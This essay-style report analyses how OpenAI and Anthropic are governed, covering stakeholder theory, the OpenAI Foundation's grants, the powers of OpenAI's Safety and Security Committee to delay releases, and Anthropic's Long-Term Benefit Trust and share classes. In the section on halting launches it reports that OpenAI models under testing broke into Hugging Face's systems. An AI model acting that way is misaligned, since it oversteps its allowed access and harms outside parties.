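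In its charter, OpenAI tried to address competition by promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. According to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had fought OpenAI's original restructuring plan, this commitment survived the recapitalization along with the rest of the charter. The commitment covers only this one situation, though, and OpenAI would have a large part in judging whether a rival qualified.

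Consent is a deeper difficulty, because the public's complaint was that nobody asked it, and well-meaning directors who act as its guardians still haven't. A patient can object to an operation done without permission, even if it went well. If labs shouldn't make the key decisions alone, as Altman's principle holds, then no arrangement inside a lab can be enough, and governments or other public bodies would have to make some of those decisions.

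A defender of these structures can rely on the weaker premise that a good structure makes a company more likely to treat the public as it should. This seems reasonable and doesn't require directors to have anyone's consent. But it is a prediction about how directors will behave, so the moral argument can't establish it.

### Objections from stakeholder theory

Business scholars had argued about similar questions for decades before OpenAI existed. In *Strategic Management* (1984), R. Edward Freeman defined a stakeholder as anyone who can affect, or is affected by, the achievement of an organization's objectives. Much of his case was practical. A company depends on its customers, suppliers, employees and neighbors, so a manager who ignores them will run it badly. In 1988, he and William Evan added a moral argument based on Kant. They wrote that a company may not treat people merely as means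 to others' ends, so those it affects should help decide its direction. They imagined a board with representatives of employees, customers, suppliers, shareholders and the local community.

Freeman's definition easily covers all of humanity if AI is as consequential as its developers believe. His practical argument applies less well, because a manager who neglects humanity may face no consequences. Employees can quit and customers can leave, but humanity as a whole has no similar way to put pressure on a company. The case for treating humanity as a stakeholder therefore rests mainly on the moral argument, which needs some limit. A criminal who hopes to misuse a model is also affected by its release, but has no legitimate claim to a say in it.

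The economist Michael Jensen objected in 2001 that a manager with several objectives effectively has none. Suppose a company tells its manager to maximize both this year's profit and its market share. If a lower price would increase market share but reduce profit, the manager has no way to choose, and no one can tell afterward whether the manager failed. Jensen thought that managers should maximize the long-run value of the firm, and that they could not do so if they mistreated important stakeholders.

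Jensen made an exception for externalities, where maximizing a firm's value may not be best for society, but he thought governments should correct these by setting the rules. Anthropic justified its structure on the grounds that AI creates such externalities and that the law had not caught up. So his theory doesn't show that an AI company should maximize its own value while the rules are inadequate.

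His practical objection still applies to PBCs, whose directors must balance several interests that the law doesn't rank. OpenAI can reply that its nonprofit has a single objective, and that OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. But nobody has a unit for benefit to all of humanity, so a board could describe either a launch or a delay as a success. Outsiders could at least check whether the directors had followed a narrower rule, such as not releasing a model that gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon.

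Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita raised a different objection in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). They argued that letting directors consider other people's interests will do little to change their decisions, because their pay and positions depend mostly on shareholders. It may even make things worse by reducing accountability, since executives can cite those interests whenever shareholders complain about poor performance.

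They tested this in a 2021 study with Kobi Kastiel. Some US states let directors consider employees, suppliers and communities when selling a company. The three examined more than 100 sales to private equity firms under such laws and found that directors had generally negotiated gains for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but had done very little to protect anyone else.

OpenAI and Anthropic have partly addressed this by changing who appoints the directors. A director appointed by a nonprofit or a disinterested trust has less reason to favor investors than the directors in that study had. Accountability is still a problem, and may be worse. Shareholders can punish a conventional board for bad decisions, but the public can't vote out Anthropic's trustees or the Foundation's directors. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that owns most of the clothing company Patagonia,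 told Latsonas he had a similar worry that managers of PBCs can appeal to several aims at once and then report on their own performance.

### Who may speak for humanity

Suppose a company can release a model now or spend six more months on safeguards. Releasing it now would bring a new treatment to patients six months sooner, saving 50,000 of the million people who have a disease. It would also add half a percentage point to the chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million people, a risk the extra work would remove. These figures are invented, and real directors' estimates would be much less certain.

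A director who counts expected deaths finds 50,000 whether the company releases or waits, so a small change in the estimated risk would decide the matter. Another director, who asks which individual has the most to lose, compares a patient's 5% chance of dying because of the delay with an ordinary person's extra risk of about six in a million, and votes to release. A third wants most to avoid the worst outcome and votes to wait. Each could sincerely claim to serve humanity, and the phrase "benefits all of humanity" doesn't show which of them is right. Anthropic's reference to long-term benefit may give more weight to future generations, but they can't be consulted.

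In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) ask who decides what the public interest is and how others can challenge that decision. Companies have tried consulting the public. Anthropic recruited 1,000 people in the United States to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models, and OpenAI funded research on democratic ways to govern AI.

Cohen and Suzor find several weaknesses in such exercises. A majority may overlook a threat that falls mainly on a minority, and Americans can't speak for everyone a model affects. Above all, the company usually picks the questions and keeps the right to ignore the answers. Interviews with people in the industry also suggest that commercial labs prefer quick consultations on narrow topics. OpenAI's 2025 commission fits this description, since OpenAI asked it about philanthropy and its advice was nonbinding.

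The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* offers stronger proposals. In one, a rotating council of experts and members of the public would advise the company, make binding decisions on some questions, or hold a seat on its board. In another, juries of specialists would judge how serious a model's test results are. Employees could also have more votes, as at the biotech firm Ginkgo Bioworks, which created employee shares with ten times the usual voting rights. *Shared Code* acknowledges that employees with a great deal of money at stake may not serve the public. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, which gives some reason for that concern.

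The proposal most relevant to releases is a golden share, which an outside organization would hold and could use to stop the company if it violated its mission in specified ways. This would give outsiders power over a launch, but the organization would need to see confidential test results beforehand, and the public would still have to trust whoever chose the organization. A council of ordinary citizens might have more legitimacy, but it would need time to learn and deliberate, perhaps more than a company would accept before every new model.

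Cohen and Suzor put more emphasis on contestation, meaning people outside a company can organize against its decisions, obtain independent information and appeal to someone whose power is separate from the company's. Critics can then raise questions the company would rather avoid. Contestation works best when the company can reverse its decision. Critics might persuade it to withdraw a faulty chatbot, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

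### The mission statement and the grants

OpenAI's tax filings have become evidence in the argument over how seriously it takes humanity's claim. In its forms for 2022 and 2023, it described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form for 2024, which Altman signed in November 2025, shortens the mission to "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, wrote in The Conversation that the change explicitly signaled OpenAI was putting profits ahead of safety.

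The change is weaker evidence than he suggests. The shorter wording matches the mission in OpenAI's 2018 charter, and Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written to oppose the restructuring, quotes almost the same words as the charity's legal purpose. OpenAI may simply have replaced a summary with its official wording. The phrase "safely benefits humanity" also still appears in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, in a passage on why the nonprofit formed its Safety and Security Committee. Ebrahim himself notes that OpenAI's website still describes the mission as requiring progress on capability, safety and positive impact together.

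Ebrahim's better point is that it is harder to hold directors accountable for a safety goal that their mission doesn't mention. The other deletion, of the phrase about financial return, may be more revealing. OpenAI had used that phrase since its founding, and Willison found it in the first tax filing, for 2016. It had been hard to reconcile with the facts since 2019, when OpenAI began taking investors' money.

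OpenAI's nonprofit gave away little while the for-profit company grew. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. In 2024, it received $4,433 in contributions and made about $7.6 million in grants. In 2025, the year of the recapitalization, it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

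The sums then grew quickly. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor promised in 2026 to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in medical research, the economic effects of AI, protection against its risks, and community programs. By early December, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

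A billion dollars is a lot for a new grantmaker, but only about 0.6% of what the Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be roughly $8 billion here. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that this rule doesn't apply because the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity. The Foundation may also have good reasons to start slowly, since most of its wealth is in shares and it is still hiring staff.

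Some of the grants have a narrower reach than the mission. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits, all in the United States. Other programs, such as research on Alzheimer's disease, could help people anywhere.

### Why money is different from influence

A person can benefit from the Foundation's grants without affecting what OpenAI releases. The grants depend on wealth that OpenAI creates largely by selling its products, whereas a decision to delay or restrict a model has to be made before the launch. Money can compensate people for some harms, such as a lost job, but not for a catastrophe that kills them. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that people tend to focus on whether OpenAI's wealth serves a charitable purpose, but that an equally important question is whether its product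 serves humanity.

The money may even make caution harder. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, OpenAI has said that keeping both shares and control lets the Foundation's giving grow with the company's commercial success. But if postponing a model reduced OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation's interests would lose about $8 billion, eight times its first-year pledge. Directors who care about curing diseases would therefore have an unselfish reason to launch on time.

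The OpenAI Foundation holds only 26% of OpenAI Group's shares but appoints all of its directors. Ebrahim reports both facts, but he confuses money with influence when he concludes from the 26% stake that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. The stake determines how much the Foundation can eventually give away, while its influence over releases comes from its power to appoint directors and from its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across the company. Without these two powers, the Foundation could still fund a great deal of medical research, but it would have no formal way to delay a model's release.

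Grants might still affect releases indirectly. The Foundation plans to pay for independent testing of AI models, and a grantee could find a danger that OpenAI's staff had missed. The finding would change a release only if executives acted on it or someone with authority over them made them act.

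## Who can stop a release at OpenAI

Until October 2025, the nonprofit's board had authority over all of OpenAI and could in principle have stopped any launch. The recapitalization then divided that authority among the Foundation's board, the company's board and the Safety and Security Committee.

### The 2019 voting rules

When OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, it allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission. The board had eight members, so at most three could hold stakes. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other five directors included Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation had invested in the partnership.

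Suppose this board had disagreed about launching a profitable model that some directors thought unsafe. If three directors held stakes, the other five would have decided, and three of those five could have stopped the launch.

The rules helped only if the board voted on a launch, and executives could launch a product without asking for a vote. OpenAI's announcement also did not specify who would decide whether a launch involved a conflict. And the rules covered only stakes in the partnership, so a director's job or holdings in other companies did not count. Altman said at the Musk trial that he had been the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity (Field and Lopatto, 2026). Read literally, the rules would therefore have let him vote on whether to stop a launch he had proposed.

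### How directors gained a power to delay

By 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, separate from OpenAI's board of directors, that reviewed models. Futurum Group's *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* quotes Microsoft's description of it from October 2023. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its use in other products. The reviewers' task included discovering what the model could do.

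Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified at the Musk trial about a model released without this review. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model itself posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to know its staff were following safety processes reliably as the technology grew more powerful.

OpenAI gave its directors a more definite role in December 2023, when it published its Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing models for catastrophic risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group would review the test reports and send them to executives and directors at the same time, according to ETV Bharat. Executives would decide whether to launch, and the board could reverse their decision. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* adds that the chief executive appointed the group's members for one-year terms and could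 overrule the group. A launch that executives approved would therefore go ahead unless the directors noticed a problem and overturned the decision.

The board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and the members that OpenAI (2024) listed included Altman and five of his employees. Four months later, OpenAI removed all six. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were his fellow directors Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay launches.

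The announcement, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), was less clear about the new power. Executives would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, "along with the full board", would oversee launches and could delay them. This could mean that the committee needed the board's agreement to delay a launch. In an update for a summit in Paris the next February, OpenAI (2025) attributed the power to the committee without mentioning the board. But OpenAI itself had given the committee these powers and could presumably have taken them back.

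### The conditions of October 2025

The committee's position became more secure when California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the recapitalization. OpenAI made its promises to California in the Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which neither side can end without the other's written consent. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments.

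Under a charter provision that both states required, OpenAI Group's directors and the committee's members may consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) would ordinarily balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests. If a three-month delay would make a model safer but cost OpenAI Group $2 billion, the directors may weigh the reduction in risk against what the public would lose by waiting, but may not consider the $2 billion.

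The example is complicated by the Foundation's shares, which would bear about $520 million of the loss. A director could argue that this money counts as part of the mission because it would pay for grants. The ban on considering stockholders' interests seems to rule out this argument, since the Foundation is a stockholder, but the memorandum does not address this directly.

The priority rule also doesn't require caution, since directors may decide that an early launch serves humanity better than a late one. OpenAI's official mission doesn't mention safety, but the Delaware Department of Justice, one of OpenAI's regulators, describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology", which suggests that it would read safety into the mission.

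Two clauses of the California Attorney General's memorandum give the committee its power over releases. The first requires OpenAI Group to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The second lets the committee require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model's risks fall within OpenAI's own limits. The second clause names only the committee, which largely removes the doubt left by the 2024 announcement. Kolter told O'Brien (2025) of the Associated Press that the agreements mostly confirmed powers his committee already had.

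If the company resists, the Foundation can remove OpenAI Group's directors, whom it alone appoints through a special class of shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change the mission, sell the business or create other shares that vote on directors. These protections last only while the Foundation keeps the special shares, which its board is free to give up.

Other shareholders can remove directors too. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites an article of the company's charter that allows removal by a two-thirds vote of shareholders, though investors can't remove more than a third of the board this way in any 12 months. Shareholders other than the Foundation held 74% after the recapitalization, so nearly all of them would have to vote together. If the company's board consists of the nine directors it shares with the Foundation,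 investors could remove three a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. This would be a slow way to force a launch, but the possibility might still worry a cautious director.

The memorandum also requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment, but the company's board decides who meets this standard. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide this training.

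The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own special rights. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. None of these clauses requires OpenAI to report that it released a model over its testers' objections, or that the committee halted a release. State officials would have to ask about such events at their regular meetings with OpenAI, which take place at least quarterly with company executives and twice a year with Foundation directors.

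### Decisions outside the priority rule

On all other matters, OpenAI Group's directors have the ordinary duties of a PBC board. Not For Private Gain criticized the priority rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where the company's commercial interests might conflict with the mission. The rule also seems to exclude pricing, fundraising and most hiring.

Some of these decisions can affect a release months later. Suppose OpenAI Group promises a large customer a new model by June and gives most of its spare computing power to the product team. The directors may treat both as business decisions. If testers ask in May for another month, the directors must ignore the cost of breaking the contract, but they have already made a delay more expensive and left the testers with less computing power.

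Nobody outside OpenAI and the attorneys general knows exactly where the boundary lies. The memorandum doesn't define "safety and security", and OpenAI has published neither the committee's contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to disclose both, and to say whether the committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. On a narrow reading, the rule might apply only after somebody has identified a danger, so directors could approve a launch on commercial grounds if no one had looked hard enough to find one. Kolter seems to read the rule broadly. He told O'Brien that his committee's concerns ranged from biological weapons to a chatbot's effects on users' mental health.

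The rule applies to directors and committee members, but executives make most release decisions, so an executive who schedules a launch to please investors has not clearly broken it. The directors break the rule if they review the launch and approve it for that reason.

### From a test result to a halted launch

Suppose OpenAI plans to launch a model in three weeks, and a tester finds that it gives novices substantial help in growing a dangerous virus. OpenAI's published policies and the memorandum suggest the following sequence:

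1. The tester reports the result to the Safety Advisory Group. The group determines whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend a delay but cannot order one.
2. Company executives receive the recommendation and make the decision, under the procedure that OpenAI (2024) described. If they postpone the launch, no director has to do anything.
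3. If they want to go ahead, they brief the Safety and Security Committee on the test results. The committee can ask for more data, require better safeguards or halt the launch.
4. OpenAI Group must then hold the model back, because its contract gives the committee a right of approval.
5. If executives launch the model anyway, the company's board can dismiss them. If that board refuses, the Foundation's board can replace its members.

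The sequence is most likely to fail at the briefing, because the committee depends on the company's staff for information. Kolter may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives whatever safety information the company's directors receive, but this doesn't help if executives tell those directors nothing. Under the memorandum, the Foundation can also demand access to the company's models, research and employees. The committee could use this access to question the tester or commission its own tests, but it would first need some reason to suspect a problem.

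The committee's power is also more secure than the steps before it. The Safety Advisory Group's role comes from the Preparedness Framework, which is OpenAI's own policy. According to Not For Private Gain, as of September 2026 OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so it did not reflect the new corporate structure or the committee's agreed power to stop a deployment. In May 2026, OpenAI published a narrower policy to comply with California and European rules. Violations of that policy can bring penalties under California law, but the policy omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibilities. OpenAI promised in August to update the older framework.

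Halting a release can also come too late, because a model can cause harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The committee's remit covers model development as well as release, so it could have stepped in if it had known. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

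There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one. In May 2026, he said under oath that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions or requests for data had ended up delaying a model on many other occasions. He also said the committee had met no pushback, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain cites.

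This testimony is strong evidence that the committee is more than a formality. But Kolter did not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respected the committee, or that the delays caused them little trouble. An outsider can't tell whether an ordinary company would have released the models sooner without knowing whether the executives had wanted to launch on schedule.

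### Shared directors and Christiano's appointment

For nearly a year after the recapitalization, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on OpenAI Group's board. In September 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board, bringing the number of directors who serve only on the Foundation's board to two of 11. Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021, also joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He advises a US government center that evaluates AI models, and in that job he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal, as announced, does not limit his work on the committee.

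The appointment came seven weeks before a deadline in the California Attorney General's memorandum, which gave OpenAI a year to have "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. The word "current" suggests that someone already on both boards would give up the company seat, and OpenAI had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving the Foundation alone. The Delaware Department of Justice asked only for two directors without company seats by then. By choosing a newcomer, OpenAI met Delaware's condition without any existing director having to leave the company's board.

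Christiano's vote may matter more on the committee than on the board. The Foundation has 11 directors, so he and Kolter would need four more votes for a majority, all from colleagues who also oversee the company. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman still serve on the committee, it has five members, and Kolter and Christiano would need only one more vote to halt a launch, whereas Kolter would have needed two before September.

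Not For Private Gain warned that even conscientious directors would struggle to keep their two roles separate. The coalition argued that if most of them became loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire directors would mean almost nothing and would mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

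The formal conflict in a release decision is smaller than this criticism implies, because directors voting on a safety question must consider only the mission, whichever board they are voting on. The greater danger is that a director who has just approved the company's revenue plan will be slow to see a launch as a safety question, or will trust the executives who say it isn't one. Neither the priority rule nor a yearly training session can do much to prevent that.

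OpenAI defends the shared boards as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together. It calls the arrangement the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The practical case for sharing directors is that a separate foundation's directors might learn about a product only after the company had committed to it. But Kolter and Christiano can follow the company's plans as observers, without a vote on its board. If observers receive enough information to oversee safety, the other nine directors could be observers too. OpenAI's better argument may be that one group of directors can settle a disagreement quickly, while two boards might obstruct each other.

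Critics also question the directors' independence from OpenAI's business. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, said that Christiano's appointment did "the bare minimum" the memorandum required. It also listed directors' outside interests, drawing on documents from the Musk trial. D'Angelo, who served on the Safety and Security Committee, held equity in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that is an OpenAI business partner. Not For Private Gain adds that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

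These ties show how much depends on the company board's own judgment of who is independent, though none shows that a director let a risky model through. The 2019 rules could at least exclude a director from a vote for holding a stake in the partnership, which was easy to check. Altman testified that he recuses himself from transactions with companies in which he has an interest, but a supplier or customer may also gain from a model's early release, when no transaction is up for a vote.

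### A part-time committee

The committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (The Verge, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026), but they work for the company he oversees. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had its own staff for this oversight, although it had hired several people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. The coalition reports that Taylor, asked at the trial about safety researchers at the nonprofit, called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was probably describing where the research takes place, but he didn't mention the committee's work.

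The shortage may be less severe than it looks. A committee of five can't repeat the company's tests, but it can ask for missing ones and refuse approval until it has the results, as Kolter says it has done. Christiano's experience of evaluating models should help the committee ask more searching questions. The OpenAI Foundation presents his appointment this way, saying its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Still, part-time members would find it hard to notice something the company hasn't told them about, such as strange behavior in an unreleased model.

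The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to supply, free of charge, the staff and services that the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. The *OpenAI Report Card* goes too far when it says that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. The company can't lawfully withhold help for the committee that the Foundation insists on, but the Foundation has to insist, and nine of its 11 directors also sit on the board of the company that would have to provide it.

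## Who can stop a release at Anthropic

Anthropic has never capped its investors' returns, so shareholders can keep everything they earn from a hasty launch. The company relies instead on control, which it has divided between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust chooses most of the directors but, unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, has no contractual right to block a launch.

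Anthropic has set aside 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, for the public in a Public Benefit Fund (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). At the offering price of $83, they were worth about $70 billion. The shares carry no ordinary votes, so the fund gives nobody a say over a release.

### A trust without beneficiaries

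In 2023, Anthropic wrote that being a public benefit corporation (PBC) did not by itself make its directors accountable to the public. It wanted the trust to provide that accountability at "key junctures", when a decision would have consequences far beyond the company.

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, as Morley and colleagues explain. Its trustees pursue a stated aim and have no beneficiaries to answer to, whereas most trusts hold property for particular people. The aim matches the company's own, and trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission. A trustee who wanted the company to stop selling models altogether would have trouble reconciling that with the trust's purpose.

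The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect new members themselves. They may not have a financial stake in Anthropic, since a trustee who owned shares would gain from an early launch, as an investor would. In October 2026, the chair was Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other members were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist whose arrival Kahn reported that month in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic had earlier announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead California's working group on advanced AI models, but he was no longer a trustee.

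In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the first five trustees, but nobody with a similar background was serving in October. Trustees choose directors and do not evaluate models, so they may mostly need experience running institutions. They still have to notice when directors are handling a technical danger badly.

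### What each class of shares decides

Anthropic set out its present structure in the share-offering documents it published in October and November 2026. It has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it decides | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the vote on general matters, including the election of three directors | Yes |
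| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the same vote | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

Selling more Class A shares does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can usually decide. Dario Amodei therefore cannot direct it alone. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that some decisions require more than a simple majority. If the founders cannot agree, the share generally follows the split among Class A votes.

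Before the listing, investors who held preferred stock elected one director, but that seat no longer exists. The Amodei siblings and a third director now depend on the general vote, which the founders control. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trust and Founder LLC can together elect the entire board.

Founder control is common among newly listed companies. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's version is unusual because the founders' voting power barely depends on how many shares they own. Each can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say in the Class F vote. For Dario Amodei, the remaining 2% would have been worth about $400 million at the offering price. All seven founders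 have pledged to give away 80%. Keeping the pledge would weaken their financial reason to rush a launch, but it would also leave them in control of a company in which other people bore nearly all the losses from a bad decision.

### A disputed launch

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the release of more capable models to tests and safeguards. Under the version that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough to deploy. They had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the trust before deploying the model. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan as the officer that month, so both people who approved launches were founders.

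Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the details of this procedure may have changed. According to Popular AI, Anthropic still excludes the trust from such decisions in its share-offering documents, which state that the trust and its trustees can give advice but have no authority over daily management or strategy.

The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), gives two examples from the charter in force shortly before the listing: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. This right may not cover an ordinary launch, because selling access to a model that runs on Anthropic's servers is different from handing the model to another organization.

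Suppose, as in the OpenAI example, that three weeks before a launch a tester finds that the model substantially helps novices grow a dangerous virus. Amodei and Kaplan consider the safeguards adequate and want to proceed, but the trustees think this is reckless. The trustees cannot cancel the launch or, as NDTV Profit notes, dismiss Amodei directly. They have to persuade the directors, who can do both.

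KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes the membership of the board's safety and risk committee, which could question the tester and bring the matter to the full board. A board committee normally has only the authority that the board delegates to it, so if the committee and the executives disagreed, the full board would probably have to settle the question. Four of seven votes would be enough to delay the launch, so the trust's four directors could delay it even if the Amodeis and the remaining director voted against doing so.

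Now suppose that one of the trust's four directors sides with Amodei, and the board approves the launch by four votes to three. The trust can remove that director, but this leaves three votes on each side. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. If the listed company has kept that rule, Amodei can still launch the model. To stop him, the trustees must also find a replacement who shares their view, all within three weeks. They can't tell the new director how to vote, because directors owe their duties to the company and must exercise their own judgment.

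The trust has not filled board seats quickly. On April 14, 2026, it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board. That majority lasted less than seven weeks, because Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, resigned in May. His seat was still vacant on October 7, when loops described the board. For at least four months after he resigned, the board had three trust appointees and three other directors, with Amodei holding the deciding vote. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston gave a qualified yes when asked, in effect, whether the trust really elects a majority of the board.

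This vacancy is the best evidence of how the trust uses its power, but it may have an innocent explanation. Recruiting a director for a company about to go public takes time, and there is no public sign that the board was divided over any launch that summer. Still, trustees who saw their majority as an essential safeguard would presumably have treated its loss as urgent.

Removing directors probably works better as a threat. A director who expects to lose the seat for approving a reckless launch has a reason to vote against it, and the trustees then don't have to act within three weeks. The threat is credible only if the trustees would learn what happened and be willing to punish it. So far their public record consists of appointments, and no published account describes them removing or warning a director over a release.

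Four directors could dismiss Amodei as chief executive, but he would keep his board seat until shareholders replaced him, and the founders control that vote. According to The Straits Times, a founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for "cause". Amodei might therefore also keep his vote in Founder LLC if the board dismissed him over an honest disagreement about safety.

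### Changing or ending the trust

Because the trust was an experiment, Anthropic included a way to revise it. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said in 2023 that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, because the stakes would be higher and revision less necessary. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe that protects shareholders from the trustees' actions.

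The override could also protect a commercial launch against the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew attention to the override and noted that Anthropic had not published its terms. The worry at the time was that a few large investors could combine to weaken the trust. That is now less likely because Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which do not ordinarily vote, and public investors cannot outvote the founders on general matters.

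The founders are now better placed to use such a power. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote through Class E shares, which Anthropic distributes almost entirely in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes have therefore given up much of their personal gain from a higher share price. They may still want their charities to receive as much as possible, which would give them the same unselfish reason to launch on time as the OpenAI Foundation's directors.

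According to loops, the charter before the listing required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders to convert the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock. The charter contained no other way to override the trust, so loops inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, a separate contract. Libnanews reports that the final prospectus also has separate conditions for amending the Class T arrangement.

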